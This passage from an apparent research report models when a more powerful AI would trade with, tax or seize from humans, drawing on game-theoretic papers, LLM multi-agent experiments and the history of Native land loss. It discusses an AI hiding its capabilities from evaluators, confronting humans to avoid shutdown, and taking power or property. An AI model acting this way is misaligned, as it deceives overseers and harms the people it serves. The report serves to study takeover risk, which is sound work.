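The result can be bad for both sides. In one of Mohseni's examples, a moderately aligned AI gives humans all the resources in the first period, when each unit is three times as productive in their hands as before AI. In the second period, each unit is ten times as productive as before AI. A 30% share of the second economy would make humans as well off as the whole of the first, so the AI could offer slightly more than 30%, keep nearly 70%, and leave everyone better off. But it can't make a promise that binds its stronger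 future self, so humans may halt.

This is the commitment problem, and partial alignment can make it worse. Mohseni calculated what humans would do for many combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. They halted needlessly in 65% of cases if the AI had no concern for them, in 86% if its alignment was 0.8, and in 43% if it was 0.99. The partly aligned AI treats people so well in the first period that they have more to lose by not halting. Needless halts disappeared only when alignment was even closer to perfect. If the AI could commit beforehand, humans would halt only when no later division could make both sides better off.

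The problem remains even if the temptation later fades. Suppose humans are sure that the AI will lose interest in their property after 15 years, and that life will then be five times as good as it would be under a permanent halt. If losing everything before then has a value of zero, they should continue only if their chance of avoiding that loss is above 20%. They also have to decide while they can still stop the AI.

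Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), thinks commitment failures are especially likely between humans and AI. He starts from a standard model in which war is a lottery that destroys part of what the sides are fighting over. If each side has an even chance of winning everything and the fighting destroys a fifth of it, each can expect 40% of the original total from war. Peace preserves the remaining 20%, which the sides can divide so that both do better than they would by fighting.

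A rapid shift in power can rule out a peaceful deal. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year, war destroys a fifth of what is being divided, and whoever wins this year also controls everything next year. If humans fight now, they can expect $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ in each year, or 1.12 in total. If they wait, the AI has to offer them only 0.08 next year, because they could expect no more from fighting then. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would get only 1.08 in total, so they fight now. A promise to give them 60% in both years would be better for both sides, but next year the AI would have no reason to keep it.

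If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 50%, waiting could bring humans as much as 1.4, and peace would be possible. Sudden shifts are therefore more dangerous than gradual ones. Goldstein expects sudden shifts because AI systems sometimes gain abilities abruptly as developers train them with more data and computing power, and because AIs may help to improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power. An AI allowed to improve itself a little would be slightly stronger in the next negotiation, and one that accepted an off switch would be weaker.

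The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If humans put their chances at 90% and the AI puts its own at 60%, they expect 0.72 and 0.48 from a war. Those shares add up to more than there is to divide, so no deal satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because tests of AI ability are a poor guide to how well an AI would fight, nobody has fought an AI before, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile. These are sensible reasons to expect mistakes, but we can't infer from them how often mistakes would lead to war.

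Mohseni adds a reason for AIs to encourage the confusion. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning one might hide its abilities to keep operating. Suppose continued operation is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators have a 40% chance of catching it. Hiding is then worthwhile if its other drawbacks amount to less than 6 for the AI. Humans may therefore not find out when the period of temptation is about to begin, and an AI that conceals its strength isn't necessarily planning to rob them.

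Goldstein limits his argument to a wide "middle" range of AI ability. Much weaker systems pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not bargain with humans, just as people don't bargain with ants. In his middle range, both sides can still hurt each other, so most of it comes before this report's middle window. A commenter on the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubts that the range is wide. If it is narrow, humans have little time in which a halt is both necessary and possible.

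An AI's wish to escape shutdown can be enough to cause a conflict even if humans own nothing worth taking. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns one unit of reward per period, with a 1% chance each period that humans will shut it down permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99, obeying humans is worth 50.25 units. A takeover, which always succeeds in the model, secures future rewards worth 99 units, so the AI gains from one if it requires a one-off sacrifice of less than about 48.75 units. In that case, people who know this should shut the AI down first. The sacrifice and the shutdown risk never change, so the AI does best to confront humans immediately or never, and the model cannot produce a peak at an intermediate stage. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting reduced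 the sacrifice. It would also change if humans gradually lost the ability to shut the AI down. At a risk of 0.1% per period, the AI would give up only about 8 units to remove the threat, and at zero risk it would give up nothing. If the sacrifice fell first and the shutdown risk fell later, the motive to escape shutdown would peak at an intermediate stage, however the AI's desire for human property changed.

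## Models in which a stronger AI trades or taxes instead of seizing

The earlier examples mostly treated human property as a stock that an AI could take once. But people also produce things, and seizing their property may destroy future income. If an AI takes a town's whole stock of zinc this year, for example, nobody may mine any next year. When seizure has this effect, even an AI that cares nothing for people may do better by taking less.

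The economist Henry Thompson develops this argument in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. His AI wants to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson first assumes that people can punish theft, then removes their protections one at a time.

### Punishment, flight, taxes and credit

While people can still punish the AI, it chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and they then decide whether to respond. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft, so it trades if it expects people to punish theft. They will punish a theft only if they lose less by recovering the zinc and imposing the penalty than by letting the theft go. If they would lose 3 from a theft and 5 from punishing it, they do nothing. The AI chooses only once, so its patience doesn't matter.

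Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. The comparison is less comforting if the AI can steal repeatedly. It could take a great deal through thefts that are each too small to be worth punishing, unless people were known to punish thefts even at a loss.

Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. People can now move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI can respond by "skimming", which means taking less than everything so that people stay. Let $S$ be what it gets in the year it steals everything, $T$ what it gets each year from skimming, and $s$ its income in each later year if people leave. Thompson assumes that $S > T > s$ and that all three are better for the AI than honest trade. With a discount factor of $\delta$, it skims if

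$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

If $S$ is 10, $T$ is 6 and $s$ is 2, the AI refrains from seizing only if its discount factor is at least 0.5. A less patient AI seizes 10 once and gets 2 a year afterwards.

The threat to leave works only if a rival would take less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be kinder, but people have no reason to move if every AI nearby would take just as much. They also can't take everything with them, since they could move a smelter but not a seam of ore.

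If a single AI rules everyone, nobody can leave. Thompson then relies on Mancur Olson's economic concept of an "encompassing interest", in which a ruler who expects to keep taking from the same people has a stake in how much they produce. The AI taxes them and leaves enough for them to keep working. The patience condition is the same as for skimming, except that income now drops to $s$ because people who have lost everything see little point in producing more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since software with backups has no natural lifespan. It might commit to a fixed tax rate if that encouraged people to produce more. If it enslaved them, it would still feed and educate them to the extent that this raised their output.

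Skimming and taxing are both expropriation, because people get nothing in return. Thompson's patient AI takes some of their property every year but leaves them enough to make taking more worthwhile the next year.

His bleakest case is an AI with only one chance to deal with a group of people, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same zinc. It would steal any surplus, so people produce only what they need themselves. They don't have to organize a strike, because nobody gains by producing zinc for a thief. To get more, the AI has to pay first and wait for delivery. Let $E$ be its gain from buying zinc, $I$ what it gets by ignoring people and doing something else, and $\beta$ its discount factor over the wait. It pays in advance if

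$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E}$$

With $E$ at 5 and $I$ at 4, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they stay at subsistence.

Thompson borrows this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI cannot take back its payment. That assumption is reasonable if the AI paid in food, which people will have eaten by then, but less so if it paid in machines.

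Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to care about future income.

### Letting the AI grow

Thompson keeps the payoffs fixed. This report adds the assumption that they change as the AI grows, which casts doubt on the claim about three conditions.

The most important payoff is $s$, the AI's income in the years after it has taken everything. Thompson sets $s$ low because people stop producing after the seizure. But the AI could put its own machines on their land, and those machines will improve as the AI grows. Suppose taxes still bring in 6 a year and a complete seizure still brings in 10 at first.

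| Yearly yield of the land with the AI's machines | Lowest discount factor at which the AI still taxes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.5 | 0.89 |
| 6 or more | none |

Once the machines can produce as much as the taxes bring in, the AI's patience no longer protects people from seizure, however patient the AI is. Beyond that point, a more patient AI has more reason to seize their property, because it gains from the seizure every year.

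Extra patience doesn't delay this for long. If the yield starts at 2 and improves by 10% a year, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers to seize after 10.7 years, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 after 11.5 years. If the yield doubles every year, both prefer to seize after about a year and a half. (These dates use the current yield. An AI that takes next year's yield into account acts about a year sooner.)

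The taxes would probably lose value too. A tonne of zinc from people is worth no more to an AI than it would cost the AI to make, and that cost falls as the AI improves. Land and energy stay valuable for longer, at least until the AI can get them more cheaply elsewhere. Thompson says that a self-sufficient AI "would have little reason to steal". That may be true of the zinc, but the AI could still want the land where it was mined or the river that powers the smelter.

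He does worry that a self-sufficient AI might harm people by accident, for instance through pollution, and suggests that the people harmed could bribe it to stop. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would have to offer something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take.

Thompson also appeals to comparative advantage. An AI with spacecraft to design may leave zinc mining to people even if it could mine better than they do. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes an economy where this kind of trade stops. One of its theorems assumes two powerful AIs and two less capable humans, with every buyer getting more from either AI than from either human. The AIs buy nothing from the humans because they do better spending the money on themselves. The humans then buy nothing from the AIs because their money would never come back.

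The theorem assumes there is no comparative advantage, so it doesn't refute Thompson. Yudkowsky's objection that an AI could get more out of people's land without them is harder to answer. Trade stops protecting humans in Mohseni's model for a similar reason.

Thompson's restraints would therefore fail at different stages of the AI's growth. Punishment fails when the AI can evade or undo anything governments try, and perhaps earlier if it runs so much of the economy that punishing it would hurt people more than the theft did. People's threat to leave for a rival AI fails when one AI far outgrows the others, when the AIs collude, or when none of them still has a use for human workers. Taxation lasts until the AI's machines can make better use of the land than its human taxpayers.

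When trade relies on credit, it is harder to say at what stage the AI is most tempted to seize property. As the AI gets better at making zinc, buying it from people becomes hardly better than ignoring them, so $I/E$ approaches 1 and the AI needs more and more patience to pay in advance. In Thompson's version, the AI then leaves people alone, because they live at subsistence and it would gain so little by robbing them. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but it can take the deposit. If the deposit is worth more to it than buying on credit, withholding production never protects people, even early in the AI's growth.

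These models can explain why temptation rises, and why it might rise later than in the running example, but not why it would fall. An insatiable AI that no longer needs people's work still wants their land, and wants it more as the land's yield improves. As before, only a proportional cost would eventually deter it from seizing the land.

In the running example, seizing property is worthwhile for the AI from year 1.7 until year 16.6, when a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything starts to outweigh the gain. If taxing people is the better option for the first 10.7 years, the dangerous period shrinks from about 15 years to six. If the AI's yield from the land improves by only 5% a year, taxing is better for almost 21 years, so there is no intermediate period when seizing is the best option. But such slow improvement is unlikely for an AI that doubles its wealth every year.

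### Power the AI could not control

An AI also needs the means to seize property. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) asks whether an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would acquire those means.

The model starts with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI begins with no power and has to spend resources to gain it. It robs the weakest people first, then uses some of what it took to become strong enough to rob slightly stronger ones. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI ends up with everything.

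Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialized goals, and that it can gain power only through an AI that specializes in gaining power. The paperclip AI would have the same problem with this specialist that humans have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would have a different goal and would be stronger than its creator, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI therefore makes more paperclips if it never switches the specialist on. It can still create research AIs, which have no means of taking anything from it. It acquires resources only through voluntary trade, so people are no worse off.

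Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI ordered the specialist to hand over its gains and then shut itself down, the specialist might keep gathering power in case it needed more, because it could never be certain that its job was done.

This worry seems plausible for a young AI that doesn't understand its own successors. But if a single AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal, it doesn't need a specialist, and Gans accepts that the danger then returns. He doesn't settle whether such an AI is possible, while Thompson assumes that a superintelligence can control any agents it creates. An AI restrained by this worry would be free to seize property once it learned to build successors it could trust, or once people gave it control of an army they had built. Neither event depends on how much humans own, so the restraint could end while their property was still worth a lot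 to the AI or long after it had become trivial.

### Property and contracts for AIs

People might also give an AI more to lose by letting it keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. They think these rights could help humans and AIs escape the prisoner's dilemma they face under current law, and that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little to help.

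A summary for the Institute for Law & AI emphasizes contracts in particular. An AI that can rely on contracts can sell its work and earn an income that it would lose by attacking humans.

Salib and Goldstein envision small transactions repeated over a long period, so that neither side can gain much by cheating on any one deal. But small deals don't limit what an AI could gain by taking everything at once. As the AI grows stronger, it also has less use for what people sell, and the courts need some way to enforce contracts against it. Property rights would help an AI make more paperclips, but it could make still more by also stealing if nobody could stop it. Goldstein argues elsewhere that AIs much stronger than humanity would not bargain with it, so the case for property and contract rights is better suited to AIs that are still fairly evenly matched with people.

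*Against Coercion* (2026) extends the idea to superintelligence. AIs would own the computers they run on and their weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. People would expand these rights gradually as each side proved trustworthy. An AI whose survival was secure would supposedly find a violent takeover inefficient. This argument mainly addresses the fear of being shut down, and an AI without that fear could still want more land.

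Under the proposal, AIs would also value the law because it protects them from one another, but a superintelligence with no rivals would have little need for that protection. Assadi's case for property rights has the same limit, since a lone superintelligence would lose little by switching to a rule that only it could own things.

Property rights might do more good by changing how companies train AIs. Assadi points out that AIs with economic rights could demand wages, so a company would recover its training costs only if its AIs wanted to pay it back. That would give companies a stronger commercial reason to build aligned AIs. An AI that wanted to repay people could still want to after they had lost the power to enforce a court order.

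### Experiments with language models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have given language-model agents a choice between trading and taking while varying their relative power. An earlier simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), does offer that choice by letting agents farm, trade, donate or rob each day. But their instructions free them from ethical restraints and tell them that successful robbery often brings more food and status, so any robbery is poor evidence of what they would do unprompted.

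The closest recent test, Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), has no trading option. Four copies of the same model share a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to 120 dollars, but if the pool falls below 12 dollars, it is gone for good. Each copy earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

Borah varied how much power one of the four had. In one version, all were equal. In another, a "boss" moved last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same 30-dollar limit as everyone else. In a third, a "king" could take everything that remained. In the last version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

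A king with any patience should hold back. Suppose the other three agents take 15 dollars each. If the king also takes 15, the remaining 60 doubles back to 120, and the king earns 20 a round, or 240 over the game. If it instead takes all the remaining 75 dollars in the first round, it earns 25 and the game ends. The king's choice is very close to Thompson's choice between taxing and stealing.

Most kings took too much for the pool to last. Compared with runs among equals, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, across eleven models, was 34.5% lower with a boss, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king that could lie. GPT-5 kept the pool alive in every run with a boss and in no run with a king. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left and ended the game almost at once. When the pool lasted to the end under GPT-4o and o3, their kings took little in the early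 rounds and a large share in the final one.

The models could calculate which option yielded more over time. Borah separately asked six of them to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds, and all six scored between 92% and 96%. Thompson's argument depends on the ruler acting on this calculation as well as understanding it. His superintelligence might do so more reliably than these models did, but the experiment is some evidence that the ability to calculate isn't enough. Borah ran each version only five times per model and changed the leader's power between games, so no leader grew stronger during a game.

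The end of the game matters in other experiments too. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents could attack each other or hold back, and 65% of the basic games ended in war. Knowing which round would be the last raised the rate of war from 0% to 100% for Anthropic's Sonnet, one of the four models tested. Letting agents talk cut the overall rate to 42.5%, while adding more players raised it to 81.3%. The last result counts somewhat against the expectation that several AIs would restrain one another, though these players had no weaker party to compete for.

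Punishment and vetoes had large effects on some models. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), agents played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Grok cooperated 16% of the time on its own and 100% of the time when a manager could punish it. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), GPT-4.1 played the representatives of three groups voting on offers. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left a group worse off. When each group had a veto, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. These results fit Thompson's first case, in which people are safe as long as they can punish the AI or refuse its terms.

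It is less clear whether more capable models exploit weaker ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that stronger models won larger payoffs in bargaining, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially well against GPT-4.1 mini. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated a market with twelve models and found no sign that stronger models aimed more of their misaligned messages at weaker ones (the odds ratio was 1.04, where 1 means no relationship). In any case, bargaining skill is different from the power to take things by force.

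Restraint might also end abruptly. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents cooperated when they valued a good similarly, but switched suddenly to acting selfishly when their valuations were far apart.

Power shifts in some of the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In every game between a rising and a declining power, models reasoned that they should act before the opportunity passed. This resembles the temptation to seize property at an intermediate stage, but Claude noted in one game that it had been told in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again.

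## The United States and Native land: seizure after resistance had collapsed

The United States was at first wary of the Native nations, but grew too powerful for them to resist. Between 1887 and 1934, Native people lost almost two thirds of the land they still had. If a stronger party loses interest once the weaker party's holdings are small compared with its own, we would expect Native land losses to have tailed off by the late nineteenth century.

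In the 1790s the federal government had good reasons to pay for land. It was short of money, had no standing army, and feared an invasion from Canada. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, argue that Native nations probably had the military advantage, partly because bows were more accurate than guns and quicker to reload. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war for the sake of a few intruding settlers would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He thought sending troops against the intruders would be fairer and cheaper.

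### When settlers bought and when they fought

In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why both sides turned to war if both preferred a settlement. Their answer, as Shawn Regan explains in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, was that it depended on how hard fighting was compared with bargaining. Better weapons made fighting easier. Bargaining was easier where a tribe had clear land rights that other tribes recognized, as farming nations in the East usually did. Plains nations that followed the bison found it harder to enforce a claim to any particular piece of land.

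As an invented example, suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the nation that owns it, and a war would cost that nation 10. If the settlers have a chance $p$ of winning and fighting costs them $F$, a raid is worth $100p - F$ to them. The settlers will buy only if buying leaves them better off than raiding, and the nation will sell only if the price exceeds what it could expect from refusing.

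| Situation | Settlers' chance of winning | Settlers' cost of fighting | Value of a raid to settlers | Prices both sides would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers are weak | 30% | 50 | −20 | 60 to 100 |
| Settlers are strong | 90% | 20 | 70 | 0 to 30 |
| Settlers are strong and an army fights for them | 90% | 0 | 90 | 0 to 10 |

As the settlers get stronger, the price of the land falls, but both sides can still gain from a deal. If bargaining itself costs the settlers 15 because it isn't clear who owns the land, they would still pay up to 15 for the land in the second case. In the third, they would attack, since even free land would leave them with only 85. The war still costs 20, but someone other than the settlers now pays for it.

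The record broadly fits this pattern. Treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?*. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's account of the same research, in which treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties ceased.

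Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this to the standing army. Before it, settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. According to Consortium News's account of their argument, a permanent army let settlers and railroad companies pass the cost of seizing land on to everyone else, and professional soldiers gained personally from war. Like the specialist in Gans's model, the AI built to acquire power, the army had its own reasons to use force once it existed.

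Anderson later estimated the size of the effect in a 1995 book (reviewed in Birzer, 2017, *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*). His regression attributes almost 11 extra battles a year to the Mexican War of the 1840s and about 25 to the Civil War. I'm cautious about the causal claim because railways, free farms for settlers and the frontier's arrival on the Plains all came in the same few decades as the bigger army.

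Dividing history into raids and trades is also a problem because a purchase can involve violence. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model what happened before the bargaining. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, which includes threats, driving away game animals and spreading disease. The Native nation chooses how much to resist, the settlers make an offer, and the nation accepts it or goes to war. In this model, settlers use violence even when they end up buying, because it lowers the price.

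*The elasticity of force*, a study from Montana State University, tested a similar theory on treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land. Many of the purchases were therefore partly expropriation. A superintelligence could likewise make life difficult for landowners until they were willing to sell cheaply, and might never need to seize anything openly.

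### From removal to reservations

Much of the land changed hands before the United States had a large army. Carlos and colleagues studied 1,855 present-day counties where Native nations first gave up land between 1790 and 1871. In half of these counties, the first transfer had taken place by the 1820s. A transfer became more likely once even a few settlers lived in a neighboring county, which suggests that settlers put pressure on land well before they occupied it.

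The courts weakened Native owners too. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that Native nations were rightful occupants of their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased. In 1831 it called the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign one. A year later it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but that didn't save the Cherokee from removal. Congress had already passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which authorized the president to offer land west of the Mississippi in exchange for land inside existing states. In 1835 a group of Cherokee willing to move signed a treaty that the Cherokee Nation considered invalid. The army then marched the remaining Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma.

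Cherokee land was productive, and prospectors had found gold on part of it. In Michigan, officials also pressed Native communities to go west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people left. Carlos and colleagues think this was probably because fewer settlers wanted the land. The Michigan communities could hardly have defeated the United States either, so the land's value to settlers seems to have mattered as well as its owners' weakness.

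California shows why a promise from the stronger side might be worthless even if its government meant to keep it. In 1851 more than 100 Native nations signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and hid them, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Senator Weller of California argued that miners would invade the reservations as soon as digging there became profitable, and that the whole army couldn't get them out. His argument differs from the usual commitment problem because it rests on the government's inability to control its own citizens. An AI that intended to leave humans alone might likewise be unable to control other AIs.

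Congress chartered a transcontinental railway in 1862 along a route that crossed Native land, and promised to extinguish the owners' title as fast as it could. In 1871 it stopped making treaties, and from then on the government acquired land by statute or presidential order. Carlos and colleagues cite Spirling's analysis of 595 agreements from 1784 to 1911, in which the language became steadily harsher, with less about friendship and more about giving things up. The language is only indirect evidence about the terms, but it fits a steady loss of Native bargaining power.

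### Allotment

Simmons's *The Indian Wars and US Military Thought, 1865-1890* dates the army's wars in the West to those 25 years. They were nearly over when Congress passed the General Allotment Act (the Dawes Act) in 1887. The act broke up reservations that tribes had held in common and gave each head of a family a plot, usually of 160 acres. The government kept the legal title for 25 years, during which the family could use the land but not sell it freely. The government classed the remaining land as "surplus" and sold it. This often included the most productive land, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*.

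The Burke Act of 1906 let officials end the 25-year protection early by issuing a "fee patent", which gave the owner full title and made the land taxable and easy to sell. McMillen (2025) counts more than 32,000 of these patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. Officials forced about 10,000 of them on the owners.

Native land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Most of the loss came from the surplus land, according to FEMA's training page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. The encyclopedia entry *Indian Reservations* gives a starting figure of 136 million acres, and EBSCO gives a final figure of 52 million. The contiguous United States has about 1.9 billion acres, so the Native share dropped from roughly 7% to 2.5%. The share was probably smaller by value, since much of the land was too poor to farm.

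The taking of Native land didn't slow much as the holdings shrank. By one count, Native people still had about 73 million acres in 1920, which implies they lost about 2 million acres a year before then and about 1.8 million a year afterwards.

Native peoples kept losing land for more than 40 years after the wars ended. Acreage lost is a better measure of seizure here than the number of battles. Battles were rare at first, then common, then rare again, but their number was bound to fall once one side could no longer fight, whatever was happening to its land.

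This history is strong evidence against the idea that a stronger party loses interest once what it could take is only a few percent of what it already has. It is much weaker evidence against the running example, where an AI facing a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything keeps gaining from seizure until year 16.6, when the stake is 0.1%. Native land in 1887 came to about 8% of all the other land in the country, a stake the example reaches in year 10. The stake in 1934 corresponds to year 12. Native land would have been a 0.1% stake only if about 2 million acres had been left.

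The United States also risked no proportional loss. Taking another reservation in 1900 would not have endangered the country, so the running example wouldn't predict restraint even at a stake far below 0.1%.

The motives for allotment were also mixed. The National Park Service's *The Department of Everything Else* recounts how Helen Hunt Jackson's *A Century of Dishonor* (1881), about the government's broken treaties, helped start a reform movement. Reformers hoped that owning farms would put Native people on an equal footing with other Americans. The historian Francis Paul Prucha credits the Act to eastern humanitarians rather than westerners who wanted the land. If he is right, the Act itself is weaker evidence of temptation than the acreage suggests, although the people who bought the land mostly just wanted land.

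### One taker and many

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim 160 acres of public land for a $10 filing fee by improving it and living on it for five years (Allen and Leonard 2022). That was less than a ten-millionth of the contiguous United States, but it gave a family without land a farm. Buying land had been much harder. In 1820 the smallest plot the government would sell was 80 acres at $1.25 an acre, in cash, and the total equaled 100 days' pay for a farm worker in Massachusetts.

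The 90 million acres lost under allotment would have given each of the 63 million people in the 1890 census less than an acre and a half, and the country as a whole could easily have done without it. But the same land would have made about 560,000 farms of 160 acres, and the tens of thousands of people who took part in the Oklahoma land runs of the 1890s wanted land for themselves.

I think the American record is most useful for the question about AI because it shows that the gain from seizing property has to be measured against the wealth of whoever takes it. The nation got richer throughout the nineteenth century, but there were always new settlers who owned very little.

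In year 20 of the running example, human property would add only about 0.01% to the single AI's wealth. If 1,000 equal AIs own that wealth instead, each has about 10.5, and human property would add almost 10% to the wealth of any AI that got all of it. If they divided it equally, each would gain only 0.01%. The one-in-a-thousand risk starts to deter the single AI in year 16.6, but it doesn't deter each of the 1,000 until ten years later.

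That assumes no new AIs arrive. An AI that starts in year 20 with 0.01, as the first one did in year 0, faces people who have already lost their leverage, so its relative temptation is highest at the start and only falls. If new AIs keep appearing, each one may become less tempted to seize property as it grows, while the population as a whole never does. The middle-peak claim could therefore be correct for a single AI and still be a bad guide to how safe people's property is.

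A poor new AI might be too weak to take anything by itself. Most settlers were too, and relied on the army. So whether poorer AIs could seize property depends largely on whether richer ones would help them, ignore them or stop them.

Jefferson wanted to stop squatters, people who settled illegally on land they didn't own, because the rest of the country would have to pay for any war they provoked. In 1807 Congress allowed the army to remove them, though the army rarely did so. As squatters gained political influence, Congress began to reward them. From 1830 a series of laws gave squatters on public land the first right to buy it at the minimum price, and Congress made this right permanent in 1841. The majority had an interest in restraining settlers only while Native nations were dangerous. Once they no longer were, restraining settlers lost politicians votes and saved very little money.

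This weakens the hope that rich AIs would protect human property in order to protect their own. Carlos and colleagues point out that settlers' property rights grew stronger as the country increasingly disregarded Native ones. Americans don't seem to have concluded from the removal of the Cherokee that their own farms would be taken next. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict with their example of a farmer who takes eggs from hens without anyone calling him a thief, and it counts against Assadi's view that robbing one group makes everybody else nervous. Assadi could reply that the government usually went through treaties, statutes and courts, which may have reassured settlers that the rules still protected them, but AIs could presumably write statutes too.

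### Why allotment ended

In 1928 the Meriam Report, a study commissioned by the government, described widespread poverty among Native people and criticized allotment. John Collier, a longtime opponent of the policy, became Commissioner of Indian Affairs in 1933. The next year Congress passed the Indian Reorganization Act, which stopped further allotment and extended the government's protection of land still in trust.

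The reformers' campaign is the obvious explanation, but demand for land had probably fallen as well. Allen and Leonard note that homesteading also effectively ended in 1934. Farm prices had collapsed, and settlers had already claimed most of the good land. If weak demand made reform easier, then the temptation to take land did fade in a sense, but because farming paid badly, not because the nation had become too rich to care. One case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

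Fletcher writes that the Supreme Court rarely extended the Constitution's protection to Native people or tribes until well into the twentieth century, when they had very little property left. Many Native people weren't citizens until 1924, and some states kept them from voting for decades after that, while the settlers who wanted their land could vote all along.

Outside support can still change the outcome. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, activists who make resistance easier reduce the settlers' violence and raise the price the settlers pay for land. Their modern example is the military veterans who joined protesters at Standing Rock against the Dakota Access Pipeline. This kind of help comes from members of the stronger group who see the weaker one as fellow human beings. People facing a superintelligence that didn't care about them could not expect such help from it, although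 some AIs in a large population might care.

The comparison may also be too gloomy because American farmers could only get land from the area around them, while an AI might find what it wants on an asteroid. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would answer that it could mine the asteroid and take the farmland too. Settlers similarly had most of a continent by 1887 but kept taking land until Congress stopped allotment, when Native people still held about a third of the land they had in 1887.

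## Foreign companies and conquered territory: two records in which seizure rose and then fell

Native nations kept losing land for decades after they had lost the power to defend it, but two other records look more like a middle peak. Governments of developing countries seized more and more foreign mines, oilfields and banks until the 1970s, and then far fewer. States conquered each other's territory for most of recorded history but have done so much less since 1945. Seizures can fall for many reasons, and these declines support the middle-peak claim only if they happened because the stronger side outgrew what it could take.

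### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". A company considering a copper mine abroad can demand good terms because it could dig in another country instead. Once it has dug the shaft and built the railway, it can't move them, so the government can raise taxes, rewrite the contract or seize the mine. In the comparison with AI, the government corresponds to the AI and the company to humanity.

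A foreign company keeps some leverage over the host government after it starts operating. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, point out that some of what the company brings, such as a trained workforce, will stay behind if it leaves. Other things, such as parts from another branch of the company, have to keep coming. Suppose a mine earns 100 a year with the company's parts and 60 without them, and the contract gives the company 30. A government that honours the contract keeps 70, so it would lose 10 a year by seizing the mine. Once local engineers can run the mine well enough to earn 75 a year without the company, the government would gain 5 a year by seizing it.

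No international court can reliably make a government keep such a contract. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) therefore examines when a government would keep it voluntarily. As in any repeated game, the government has to gain more from future dealings than from seizing now. In the model, the company invests too little at first and then more over time, in some cases until investment reaches the efficient level. Meanwhile, the company's expected future returns decline, as Vernon's account would suggest.

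In an invented example, a company pays the government 2 a year for three years and 6 a year after that, and the government has a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, the payments are worth about 49 to the government, so the company can safely keep equipment worth up to 49 in the country. The safe amount rises to about 52 after one year, 56 after two and 60 after three. Even in the first year, when it receives only 2, the government has a reason not to seize the equipment, because it expects the later payments of 6.

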